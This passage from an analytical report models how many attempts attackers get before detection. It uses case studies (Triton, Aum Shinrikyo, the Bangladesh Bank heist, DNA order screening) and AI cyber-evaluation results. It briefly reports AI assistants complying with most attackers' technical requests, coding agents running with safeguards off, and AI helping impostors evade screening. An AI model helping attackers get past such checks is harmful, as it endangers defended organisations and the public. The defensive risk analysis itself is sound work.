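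A shared warning could achieve much of the effect of a ban. If the first refusal led the other nine companies to examine the buyer's orders so closely that each had only a 1% chance of accepting a dangerous one, the chance that at least one of the ten accepted such an order would be 18%, compared with 65% without a warning. Legitimate customers could still buy DNA after answering more questions. The warning would have to arrive before the other companies shipped, or they would have to get the goods back, as Carolina Biological Supply did.

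### What an AI model can change about an order

After giving up on his phenol order, Aldawsari looked for another way to get the chemical. An AI model can make such a change of plan faster and at almost no cost. But if the new plan also needs something only a supplier can provide, the buyer has to place another order, which is another live attempt.

Suppose a buyer has an unlimited supply of new plans, each of which needs one order with a 10% chance of acceptance. If refusals have no consequences, some supplier will eventually accept. If d is 24%, the chance that a supplier ever accepts is 32% with unlimited plans and 31% with ten. The extra plans add only about one percentage point because each one exposes the buyer to the same risk of a report.

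AI can help the buyer more by raising p. The Scientist warns that screening becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function. NTI wants NIST to test screeners against sequences designed by AI. Customer checks may weaken too, because the IGSC's current protocol recommends making sure that customers seem knowledgeable and consistent, and a language model could help an impostor seem so. Proof of legal authorisation, which the British guidance requests in some cases, is better evidence if the supplier confirms it with whoever issued it.

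Even a well-disguised order gives the supplier a sequence, a delivery address and a payment. If the supplier keeps the sequence on file, it can check the order again when screening software improves, and investigators can look it up if they come to suspect the buyer for another reason. In June 2026, an open letter from scientists, technologists and former White House officials therefore asked for mandatory record-keeping as well as screening, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a US government page, recommends that everyone involved also keep records when sequences of concern change hands after the sale.

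*Benchtop synthesizers*, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory, could take the supplier out of the process. Someone who owned one without built-in screening could make DNA that a supplier would have refused to make, and no outsider would see the request. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. As with passwords that a service protects with a secret key in separate hardware, each request has to pass a check that the user doesn't control, so someone can notice when a request fails.

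## Visible failures that did not stop the next attempt

Noticing a failed attempt does little to help a defender who doesn't recognise it as part of an attack, or recognises it too late. In 2017 intruders accidentally shut down part of a Saudi petrochemical plant and remained in its network long enough to do it again. In 1993 a failed attack in Tokyo by the sect Aum Shinrikyo drew more than a hundred complaints in one day. A year later the sect killed seven people by another method. In 2016 thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. Most of their payment orders failed, but they still got $81 million.

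### Two shutdowns at a Saudi plant

Large chemical plants have a *safety system*, a set of controllers that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. At Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea, Triconex controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric protected against explosions and releases of hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill within moments. In 2017 intruders installed malware on these controllers that could have kept the safety system from acting in an emergency. Investigators later named the malware Triton or Trisis.

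On a Saturday evening in June 2017, when few staff were on duty, one controller failed and part of the plant shut down. Accounts of the investigation differ. E&E News reports that Schneider specialists tested the controller at the plant and then took it to a laboratory. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Schneider says it had nobody on site and that the plant removed the processors and sent them in. The laboratory found no fault and returned them. It could not have discovered an attack, because cutting the power had erased the processors' memory.

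Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the second shutdown at a Saudi plant, said the inquiry into the first one, in June, had covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). The plant blamed the first shutdown on a malfunction and restarted. Gutmanis said the intruders ran their programs several more times in June and July.

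The second shutdown was on Friday 4 August, again at the weekend, and involved six controllers. (Dark Reading dates it to 7 August.) This time the plant's staff found signs of an intruder. Logs showed that someone had sent unauthorised changes to the controllers, and staff traced these to a computer with an unexplained remote connection. But they were still not sure what they were dealing with. Gutmanis told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the plant first asked for a security analyst to join a phone call as a precaution. The callers described mechanical problems and mentioned only the August shutdown.

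Gutmanis and colleagues from the oil company Saudi Aramco, which owned part of the plant, arrived about two weeks after the shutdown. Management had already restarted the plant because leaving it idle was expensive. The team found the malware on an engineering computer and copied the machine's contents. When they looked again, somebody had deleted the malware, which meant the intruders still had access. The plant then hired the American security company FireEye to remove them. E&E News reports that the intruders resisted removal and found a way around the extra login check the plant introduced.

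The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an American indictment that accuses a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute of taking part in the attack. It alleges that the programmer and others were seeking the ability to cause physical damage when they set off both shutdowns by mistake. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the indictment says they used an early version of Triton the first time and an updated version several weeks later. They allegedly searched the company's files after the second shutdown to find out how it had responded, and in 2018 allegedly tried and failed to break into an American company with similar refineries.

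The plant lost about a week of production in the June failure, but the intruders were not set back. The stopping probability d was close to zero for that failure, and the success probability p may even have risen, since they had time to change the malware. They could also see that nobody was looking for them. The August failure hurt them much more because it gave investigators a copy of the malware. FireEye described it publicly that December, so other plants could look for it too.

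Blaming the equipment in June was understandable, because nobody then knew of any malware that attacked safety systems. But a security check could be worthwhile even without certainty of an attack. If a check would have kept the plant idle for one more day and prevented the second week-long outage, the savings in lost production alone would have justified it at any chance of an attack above one in seven. The danger to workers would justify a check at a far lower chance.

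### Aum Shinrikyo's failed attacks

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio in Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later tried to cause one. Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the group about its weapons for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), in a project led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises what they learned about the group's biological attacks.

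| Date | What the group did | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Sprayed a liquid it thought was toxic near two US naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament | None, because the authorities did not notice |
| Autumn 1990 | Bought land fraudulently | Police arrested three leaders, and the group dismantled its weapons facilities |
| June and July 1993 | Released anthrax bacteria from its Tokyo headquarters | Officials took samples but did not test them for microbes |
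| 1993, other attacks | Released more bacteria from a truck, and tried to poison individuals and people at a subway station | None reported |
| June 1994 | Released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people | Police suspected a local resident |
| March 1995 | Released sarin on the Tokyo subway | Police raided the group two days later |

*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) describes how neighbours noticed a problem at once and how local officials responded. Five residents complained of a foul smell on 29 June 1993, and there were 41 complaints the next day. Officials asked to inspect the building, but the group refused. On 1 July, when mist was coming off the roof, residents made 118 complaints. Officials collected a dark fluid from the side of the building and refrigerated it.

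Under pressure from residents, Asahara agreed on 2 July to stop and leave the building. When officials got inside two weeks later, the equipment was gone. The public learned what the mist had been only in May 1996, and a laboratory received the one remaining sample only after November 1999. The sample contained a strain of anthrax bacteria that vets use as a vaccine and that is generally harmless to healthy people. A later survey of doctors in the area found no cases of anthrax.

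The complaints stopped releases from that roof, but the group carried on from a truck. Officials and neighbours had treated the mist as a nuisance, which ended when the group left. In the stopping model, d was close to one for the building but close to zero for the group. An assessor who finds that a failure led to a response still has to check whether that response took away anything the attacker needed.

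Officials also had little reason to think of a biological weapon. According to Takahashi and colleagues, this was the first documented attack with airborne anthrax bacteria, and nobody had fallen ill in a way that pointed to anthrax. The environmental officials had the sample, while the police already suspected Aum of abductions but lacked strong evidence. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) traces Aum's crimes, which included murders and kidnappings, back almost to the date it became a legal organisation.

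#### What the failures said about later attacks

The number of times Aum had failed would have been a poor predictor of what came next. If every release used a harmless strain, p for that method was zero, and repeating it a hundred times would not have helped. Aum's chances improved because it switched to a different weapon. An announcement of the study by its publisher, the think tank CNAS (2011), quotes its comparison with Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded. A long run of failures with one method is good evidence about that method, but much weaker evidence about a group willing to try others.

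The Matsumoto attack killed people, so it succeeded, but it also gave the police a chance to prevent the next one. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article about a Japanese police chief's memoir, says that local police fixed on a resident as their main suspect and were slow to consider other explanations. On 1 January 1995 the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reported on its front page that there was sarin residue in the soil near one of the Aum group's buildings, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. The subway attack eleven weeks later made more than 6,000 people ill, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

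#### What police pressure did

Police pursuit of Aum was "remarkably lax", according to the study's observations, which Lawfare reprinted. Even so, occasional police action, or just the expectation of it, badly disrupted the group's work on weapons. The arrests in 1990 were for land fraud, and the police did not know the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled their facilities, and did not take up biological weapons again until 1992. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that police action made the group shelve its programmes several times.

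In 1995 the prospect of a raid may have had the opposite effect. The article on the memoir reports a police officer's claim that Aum attacked the subway because it had learned of a planned raid. Axelrod and Iliev's model of when to use a tool may explain why the two episodes went so differently. In 1990 Aum had no working weapon, so it could only hide or abandon what it was building. By 1995 it had sarin. A weapon that the police are about to seize has a persistence close to zero, so under the model it is best used at once. If the officer is right, police pressure did the most good early, while the attempts were still failing.

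Bleek concludes that the group grew bolder because of the lack of consequences for its earlier actions, and recommends responding firmly to smaller crimes. A lawyer for the subway victims told ABC News that the attack could have been prevented, while the police officer said that nobody could have foreseen it. One unusual group is too little evidence to tell how often firm action works, but the 1990 arrests show that police can interrupt a series of attempts without knowing about it.

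### Payment orders sent in one burst

In February 2016 thieves stole the credentials that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, used to authorise payments. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the thieves then sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank had billions of dollars on deposit. There were about 35 orders, for payments totalling nearly $1 billion to recipients in the Philippines and Sri Lanka.

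The New York Fed stopped most of the fraudulent transfer requests because it had questions about the recipients, but it cleared five, according to a Bangladesh Bank document described by Fortune (2016). It marked those five for review only later. Four of them moved $81 million to the Philippines, where the money went to casinos and casino agents. Fortune (2016) reported in June that it was still missing.

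The fifth payment was $20 million for a Sri Lankan foundation, but the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the money on, noticed the error and asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and the $20 million came back.

Fortune's *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016) gives the misspelling part of the credit for preventing a far larger loss. The misspelling directly saved $20 million. The New York Fed had separate reasons for suspicion, since the orders included unusually many payments to private recipients, and it alerted Bangladesh Bank, as IBTimes UK reports. The Fed might well have stopped the other orders even if the thieves had spelled everything correctly.

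#### The weekend and the clock

ABA Journal's *Apparent cyberthieves used Bangladesh bank codes to get $100M* reports that the thieves sent the orders on a Friday, when Bangladesh Bank is closed for the weekend, apparently by design. Dhaka is 11 hours ahead of New York in February, so an order sent at 1 a.m. on Friday in Dhaka arrives at 2 p.m. on Thursday in New York. The New York office is open then, while the people who could say that the order is false are asleep and have the next two days off.

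Suppose both banks work from nine to five, and someone in New York sends a question to Dhaka at noon on Thursday. Staff in Dhaka read it at nine on Sunday morning, which is ten on Saturday night in New York. Even if they answer immediately, nobody in New York sees the reply until nine on Monday morning, 93 hours after the question was sent. The same exchange takes 21 hours if it starts at noon on a Monday. The time difference accounts for most of a day's delay, and the banks' different weekends add three days.

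A slow reply does no harm if the bank holds the payment until the reply arrives, so the orders that the New York Fed held back were safe however long Dhaka took. The delay mattered for the payments that had already gone out, because it gave the thieves days to move the money out of reach.

#### Why an alarm could not deter the rest

The thieves sent each order without waiting to see whether the previous one had worked, so the others were already in New York when the first one failed. An alarm can lock attackers out or make them give up, but it has no effect on attempts they have already made.

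Suppose each of 35 orders has an independent one in seven chance of clearing, which would give five payments on average. If the thieves send the orders one by one and the bank freezes the account at the first refusal, they have a 14% chance of getting any money, and on average only 0.17 payments clear. If they send all 35 at once and the bank judges each order separately, their chance of getting any money is 99.5%. Freezing the account after a refusal makes no difference in the second case, because there are no later orders to stop.

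A burst also gives the defender more to notice. If the bank had held all the orders until someone reviewed them together, the suspicious ones would have cast doubt on the five that cleared. Under that rule, even a 7% chance of spotting each false order would give a 92% chance of spotting at least one of the 35, which would be enough to stop them all. So whether a burst helps the thieves depends on whether the bank reviews the orders individually or together.

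In its document, Bangladesh Bank accused the New York Fed of a "major lapse". The New York Fed replied that the orders were fully authenticated and that it had followed standard procedure. Both may be right, because standard procedure was to check whether an order carried the right codes, and the thieves had stolen them.

### Four stages between a failure and a lockout

The examples of the cloud intrusion and the refused orders treated the stopping probability d as a product of three chances. The cases here call for four, because people can notice a failure without understanding that it is part of an attack:

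d = chance that someone notices × chance that they understand × chance that they act × chance that they act in time.

Each chance assumes the previous stage succeeded, and "in time" means before the next attempt. The table shows how far the defenders got in each case.

| Failed attempt | Noticed | Understood as an attack | Acted on | Before the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, June 2017 | Yes | No | – | – |
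| Triton, August 2017 | Yes | Yes, after about two weeks | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone has reported |
| Aum, early 1990 | No | – | – | – |
| Aum, summer 1993 | Yes | No | Only as a nuisance | – |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because the thieves had already sent the other orders |

For Triton and for Aum's release in Tokyo, the breakdown came at the second stage. Dozens of people knew something had happened, but in both cases they had an innocent explanation. An innocent explanation can be worse than none because it gives everyone a reason to stop looking. At Bangladesh Bank, people understood and acted quickly enough to save most of the money, and the breakdown came at the last stage.

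A response can also break down at the third stage, as when a supplier refuses a suspicious order without reporting it.

Because d is the product of the four chances, it can't be higher than the lowest of them. Suppose they are 90%, 20%, 80% and 50%. Then d is 7.2%, so fewer than one failure in ten leads to a lockout in time, even though a defender with 90% coverage may think the network is well monitored. A patient attacker with p = 0.1 succeeds 61% of the time. Better sensors that raised the first chance to 100% would lower this only to 58%, while doubling the second chance to 40% would lower it to 44%.

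The formula leaves out interruptions that have nothing to do with the failure. The police who arrested Aum's leaders in 1990 had not noticed any of the releases, so the formula's product would have been zero, but the arrests still interrupted the series of attempts for more than a year. An assessor can add a separate probability for such interruptions, though it is hard to estimate.

When the defender can undo an attempt, the last stage also has a second deadline, after which the attempt can no longer be undone. Deutsche Bank questioned the $20 million transfer after the New York Fed had cleared it, but before anyone in Sri Lanka could spend the money. Banks can recover money for a while after a payment, and a security team can still delete a phishing email that nobody has opened, but nobody can undo a release of toxic gas.

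### More alerts than anyone can check

Monitoring software has made the first stage the easiest for many companies, but it leaves people with more alerts than they can check. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), apparently written by a security company, covers about 16.9 million alerts from corporate security centres. AI tools and agents triggered about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, doubling about every six weeks.

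The analysts classed 94.1% of the alerts as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards turned off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. Programmers' AI agents routinely open command lines, read stored passwords and download software, and detection software can't distinguish this activity from the start of an intrusion.

If an analyst needed ten minutes for each alert, checking all 73,000 would take about 12,000 hours, or roughly 800 hours for every real attack. No team would do this. If a team has time for one alert in twenty and picks them at random, a real attack has a 5% chance of being seen by an analyst, even though the software noticed all of the attacks.

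These figures cover only 0.43% of alerts. The article does not break down the rest in the same way, so the share of attacks among them may be quite different. A company that sells help with alerts also has an interest in describing them as a growing burden. But the explanation is plausible, and it means that a company can weaken its own defences by letting staff use AI agents, even if no attacker uses them.

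### Sorting alerts with AI

AI could also do much of the checking. Suppose a model reads every alert and passes on 95% of real attacks and 1% of everything else. Out of 73,000 alerts, it would pass on about 14 of the 15 attacks and 730 false alarms. The team that could check only one alert in twenty would have time to check the whole shortlist, and the chance that a person sees a real attack would rise from 5% to 95%.

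If every failed attempt raises an alert, and the team stops the attacker before the next attempt in half of the attacks it sees, d rises from 2.5% to 47.5%. A patient attacker with p = 0.1 then has a 19% overall chance of success, down from 82%. Few other changes would help a defender as much. But if alerts kept multiplying as fast as they did from February to June, the shortlist would be too long for the same team to review after about three months.

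The error rates in this example are invented, and a model's real error rates probably depend on how closely an attack resembles earlier ones. In June 2017, a model trained on past incidents could have attributed the failure to the equipment, as the engineers did, because there had been no earlier attack like Triton to learn from.

A model might have done better by combining warnings that went to different people. Darknet Diaries reports that plant staff saw a daily alert that some controllers had been left in a setting that allowed changes, and cleared it each time. Investigators also found that antivirus software had flagged a password-stealing tool, and that someone had been connecting to engineering computers from the office network. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX told Dark Reading that nobody had clearly defined which team was responsible for checking that the security controls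 worked.

Suppose that an unexplained shutdown has a 1% chance of being an attack, and that each of three other warnings is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times. If the warnings are independent, one raises the chance to 9%, two to 50% and three to 91%. Someone who sees only the shutdown would reasonably call it a fault, but would call for help after seeing the other three warnings as well. The daily alert would have been much weaker evidence, because staff evidently saw it when nothing was wrong.

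Sorting alerts would not have helped with Aum, because the key evidence was in a test tube and no software would have revealed it without a different laboratory test. Officials would also have needed the legal power to enter the building before the group removed its equipment.

### When the attacker is faster

Faster AI attackers make the last stage harder. About two months passed between the two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh, which would have been enough time to find the intruders if anyone had looked. In August, outside investigators took about two weeks to arrive. If AI had let the intruders prepare a new version of their malware every day, they could have made 14 more attempts while the plant waited for help. Even with a 10% chance of success each time, they would have had a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

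But speed would have changed nothing after the June shutdown, because no response was coming. At Bangladesh Bank, the gap between orders was already close to zero, so AI could not have shortened it. A faster attacker gains most against defenders who understand failures and respond to them, but take hours or days to do it. Those defenders may have the best security teams, and their d could fall sharply even if the teams work as well as before.

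The obvious remedy is to let software act on alerts without waiting for a person. In the earlier example, the software would act on 744 alerts, only 14 of which are real attacks. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the software does. Holding a payment for a few hours or disconnecting one laptop by mistake does little harm and can be reversed later. Shutting down a chemical plant for a week does much more harm, and a company that did so by mistake a few times would soon turn the automatic response off.

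## Estimating how many attempts an attacker gets

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardened test network. To do that, an organisation has to use a success rate from an undefended test to estimate the chance of success against its own defended systems. Irregular says that for attacks on one sensitive system, an assessor should consider how much exposure the attacker can tolerate and how many attempts the attacker could make before detection. The stopping formula can combine these into a single figure.

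### Which target, and which failures count

The assessor first has to decide whether the attacker wants one particular target or would accept any of many targets. Suppose a company wants to know how likely an AI-assisted group is to steal its customer database, starting with access to one machine on its network. The group wants only this database, so the company is a named target, and the group can't make up for failures there by succeeding elsewhere.

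The assessor also has to define an attempt and keep to that definition. Here an attempt is a whole intrusion, from the first machine to the database, so p and d both have to describe whole intrusions. A wrong password along the way doesn't count as a separate attempt.

The next decision is which failures the company would never see. The group can test its exploits on its own copies of the company's software, but it can't rehearse against the company's staff or the exact layout of its network. Private trials raise p, and their value is easiest to see if the stopping formula is written in odds. For an attacker with no limit on attempts, it becomes

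P / (1 − P) = [p / (1 − p)] / d.

The attacker's overall odds of success are the odds that a single attempt succeeds divided by d, the probability that a failed attempt stops the attacker. A private check that triples the odds that a single attempt succeeds therefore helps the attacker as much as cutting d to a third.

### Success under live defence

The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 6 of 10 runs. Suppose the target company's network is about as hard to attack, and its security software would interrupt half of the runs that would otherwise succeed. Each attempt would then have a 0.3 probability of success.

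Both numbers are uncertain. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and the effect of the defence is a guess. In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an AI defender sometimes stopped the attacker completely and sometimes made no difference. They concluded that the result depends on the network and on the quality of the defender's actions. No standard discount for defended networks would fit both outcomes. If between a quarter and four fifths of otherwise successful runs would still succeed against the company's defences, p could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.55.

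More runs on the undefended network would help little. If the model succeeded in 60 of 100 runs instead of 6 of 10, the plausible range for p would narrow only to about 0.15 to 0.49, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the defence.

### From a failed attempt to a lockout

The assessor estimates d from the four stages between a failure and a lockout. Suppose the company notices 60% of failed attempts, recognises half of those as part of an attack, and shuts the group out in time in 80% of the cases it recognises. The last figure covers both acting and acting in time. Then

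d = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24,

and the group's overall chance of getting the database is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.24 × 0.7), or 64%. That is worth about 2.9 attempts with no risk of lockout. Five live attempts already give the group a 61% chance, so it gains very little from being able to afford a hundred.

The estimates of p and d have to be consistent. In this example, seven attempts in ten fail, and security software interrupts three of those seven. The company's systems have registered those three, so the chance of noticing a failure is at least 43%. Interrupting an attempt still does much less to stop the group than locking it out. The software may delete a malicious program while the group keeps a stolen password, and the company may not realise that the program was part of a larger attack.

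The chance of noticing an attack depends heavily on the defender's tools. AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems with the same defences, and one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, however, the attackers set off many alerts by scanning the network and guessing passwords. A figure from either case could be badly wrong for a company with different tools.

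It may be easier to measure d as a whole. A company can ask a red team to stage intrusions that fail, without warning the staff who watch the network, and count how many end with the team shut out. If 5 of 20 do, the estimate of d is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 49%. At p = 0.3, the group's overall chance would be between 47% and 83%. That range is wide, but it is based on tests of the company's own staff and equipment.

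### Attempts made at the same time

The formula assumes that the company has a chance to react after each failure. If the group instead starts three independent intrusions at once through different machines, it has a 66% chance of at least one success before the company reacts. This is slightly higher than its chance of success with an unlimited series of attempts made one at a time.

The assessor can treat each burst as one large attempt. If each failed intrusion has its own 24% chance of leading to a lockout, a burst in which all three fail ends the group's access 56% of the time. Repeated bursts of three then give the group a 77% chance of success overall. But three simultaneous intrusions may also make it obvious that the company is under attack. If a failed burst always led to a lockout, the group's chance would be 66%, and attacking in bursts would gain it almost nothing.

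Attempts on other organisations need a separate calculation. If the group would accept the database of any of five similar companies, and the companies didn't warn each other, it would have a 99% chance of getting at least one. Each company's chance of losing its database would still be 64%. A government worried about the whole industry needs the 99% figure, and an individual company needs the 64% figure.

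### From best guesses to a range

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses. The ranges for the three stages are illustrative.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Overall chance | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability (p) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.55 | 32% to 84% | 3.6 to 2.3 |
| Failure noticed | 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.9 | 70% to 54% | 3.4 to 2.2 |
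| Understood as an attack | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 90% to 50% | 6.4 to 1.9 |
| Acted on in time | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.95 | 78% to 60% | 4.3 to 2.6 |
| Attempts the group can afford | no limit | 3 to no limit | 54% to 64% | 2.2 to 2.9 |

The success probability has the largest effect on the overall chance, but it hardly changes the effective number of attempts. That number depends mostly on whether staff understand what they are seeing, but only because the company knows least about that stage. The three stages multiply together, so halving any of them has the same effect on d.

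The overall chance is 13% if every input except the budget is at the end of its range that is worst for the group, and 99% if those inputs are all at the best end. Neither is likely, because the guesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction. A *Monte Carlo simulation* avoids this problem by drawing a random value for each input, calculating the result, and repeating the process thousands of times. If the ranges for p and the three stages are 95% intervals and their errors are independent, about 95% of the results fall between 30% and 93%. The company should report that range along with the 64%.

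Where there are no data, the ranges have to come from experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, though reviewers who catch deliberate errors may still miss unintentional ones.

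### Attempts in published risk models

The same group has published the most explicit treatment of attempts, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, led the work. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, the researchers multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They separate attackers from attempts because, according to the methodology paper, AI may tempt more people to attack and may also let each of them attack faster. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), made the same separation.

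One of the nine examples is a ransomware group of about ten people that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. An attempt begins when the group launches an exploit against a vulnerable machine, so merely scanning for such machines doesn't count. Murray and colleagues found no direct data on failed attempts and estimated the number, before any help from AI, in three ways:

- The group's working time would allow about 150 attempts a year.
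- Criminals' known successes, with an assumed success rate of 10%, imply about 350.
- One ransom payment a month, if 30% of victims pay, would take about 400.

The final estimate was 200 attempts, with a range from 75 to 500. The second and third figures both depend on the assumed success rate and would be half as large if the true rate were 20%.

This group will attack any vulnerable company, so we can estimate its break-ins by multiplying attempts by the success rate. At 10%, 200 attempts a year give 20 break-ins. Multiplying would be wrong for an attacker with one specific target, because 200 planned attempts on that company would still give 20 break-ins, whereas the stopping formula with d = 0.24 gives a 32% chance of breaking in at all.

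The model has no separate term for what happens after a failure. In the ransomware example, the researchers did not make evading detection a separate step, because the other steps' chances of success already include its effect. This approach can account for a defender who interrupts an attempt, but not for one who makes the next attempt harder. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker may leak identifying information in a partly failed step and do worse later, and that they did not model how defenders would respond to AI. They expect others could easily add such responses.

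Test results also enter the model under a looser standard than the one given to experts. The methodology paper defines "can" for experts as succeeding at a task more than nine times in ten. The benchmark score, however, represents the hardest task the AI model can complete in a single-run test, and a model that solves a task half the time has an even chance of passing. The stricter definition suits an attacker who gets one attempt, but it excludes a model that succeeds once in ten tries, which would be quite useful to a group that attacks 200 companies a year.

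When Murray and colleagues compared attackers with and without AI, the number of attempts was never the largest reason for a change in risk. This is weak evidence that attempts don't matter, because human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks. A language model playing five invented security specialists estimated it for the other eight. On the one attack that both assessed, the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attempts were up to 70% lower than the experts' estimates. The model's reasons for expecting few extra attempts included a greater risk of police detection, so the stopping probability may have influenced the results without appearing in the formula.

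The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) has no numerical term for attempts or detection. It describes how members of the Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do to need those safeguards. According to the report, thresholds based on the risk itself would be more direct but are hard to apply reliably.

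Some of the thresholds refer to the target's difficulty. Meta's covers the automated takeover of a company network that is, for example, fully patched and protected by an extra login check. OpenAI's refers to "reasonably hardened targets". Those protections lower p, but the descriptions don't specify whether anyone is watching the network. Anthropic's threshold mentions intrusions that are hard to detect, and another of Meta's requires "reliable" exploitation, which is close to requiring a high chance of success on a single attempt. The Forum's report also warns that simulated networks may lack defenders. A company could follow the report closely without estimating how many live attempts its model's users would get.

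In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco (2025) argue that assessors of a model's risk must consider how often attackers would use its abilities and how much harm would follow, as well as the abilities themselves. Their framework does not include the number of attempts an attacker gets. They treat detection only as a reason for attackers to adopt AI, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that helps them get past existing defences. They applied the framework to AI assistants that answer attackers' technical questions. The three models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4, complied with at least 90% of the test requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly, but they judged the overall risk to be moderate, partly because the assistants did little to increase the scale of attacks.

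The password researcher Cormac Herley argues that scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers don't waste time on anyone else. If he is right, someone assessing such scams should count conversations rather than emails as attempts, because a scammer can send practically unlimited emails but has limited time for replies.

Lohn's is the only published model discussed here that gives each attempt its own chance of detection, but it does not split detection into the stages that a company could improve.

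### What different test measures show

The choice of measure can change which AI model looks more dangerous. Suppose each attempt by model A costs $1 and has a 10% chance of success against any target. Each attempt by model B costs $20 and has a 90% chance of success against 70% of targets, but no chance against the rest. For both models, one in three successful runs triggers no serious alert.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
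|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success | 10% | 63% |
| Best-of-50 success | over 99% | 70% |
| Expected cost per success | $10 | $32 |
| Success before the first serious alert | 3% | 21% |
| Overall chance against a target with d = 0.24 | 32% | 68% |

B is more than twice as likely as A to succeed against a randomly chosen defended target, even though A looks like the greater threat when measured by best-of-k success and cost per success.

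Something similar happens with real models. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of ordinary banking work, a Gemini model and an Opus model each tried 25 tasks eight times. Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for Opus. But Opus completed six tasks all eight times, and Gemini completed none that reliably. The two-task gap could easily be chance, but the results show that one model can have higher best-of-k success while the other is more reliable. The chance that every attempt succeeds also matters to an attacker who needs a run of successes, as the fraudsters who targeted Arup did for their 15 transfers.

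#### Best-of-k success as a cautious estimate

Developers have good reason to use best-of-k success when deciding whether to release a model. They don't know who will misuse it or against whom, and some attackers will be able to practise in private or choose among thousands of targets. Testers may also get less out of the model than a determined attacker would, and counting any success in k runs leaves some margin for that. If a model fails every one of many long runs, the developer has fairly good evidence that most users couldn't carry out the attack with it.

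Best-of-k success can be a cautious estimate, but it may be too low if an attacker makes more than k attempts, gives the model more time, or has help from skilled people. For example, an estimate from ten runs is not an upper limit for someone who can make a thousand private trials.

The main objection is that caution about the overall level of risk doesn't rank threats correctly. A company with a limited budget has to decide which attack to prepare for first. If it chose by best-of-50 success, it would prepare for model A and leave itself more exposed to model B.

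#### Single-attempt success alone

Reporting only single-attempt success has the opposite weakness, because it can understate the risk. At a 5% success rate, a group that made 200 attempts a year on different companies would break into ten of them on average. An attacker who could practice on a good private copy of the target might raise the same 5% to near-certainty before making any live attempt. Single-attempt success is the right figure for a specific target that allows one attempt and that nobody can rehearse against, but few targets meet all of these conditions.

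#### A curve over k

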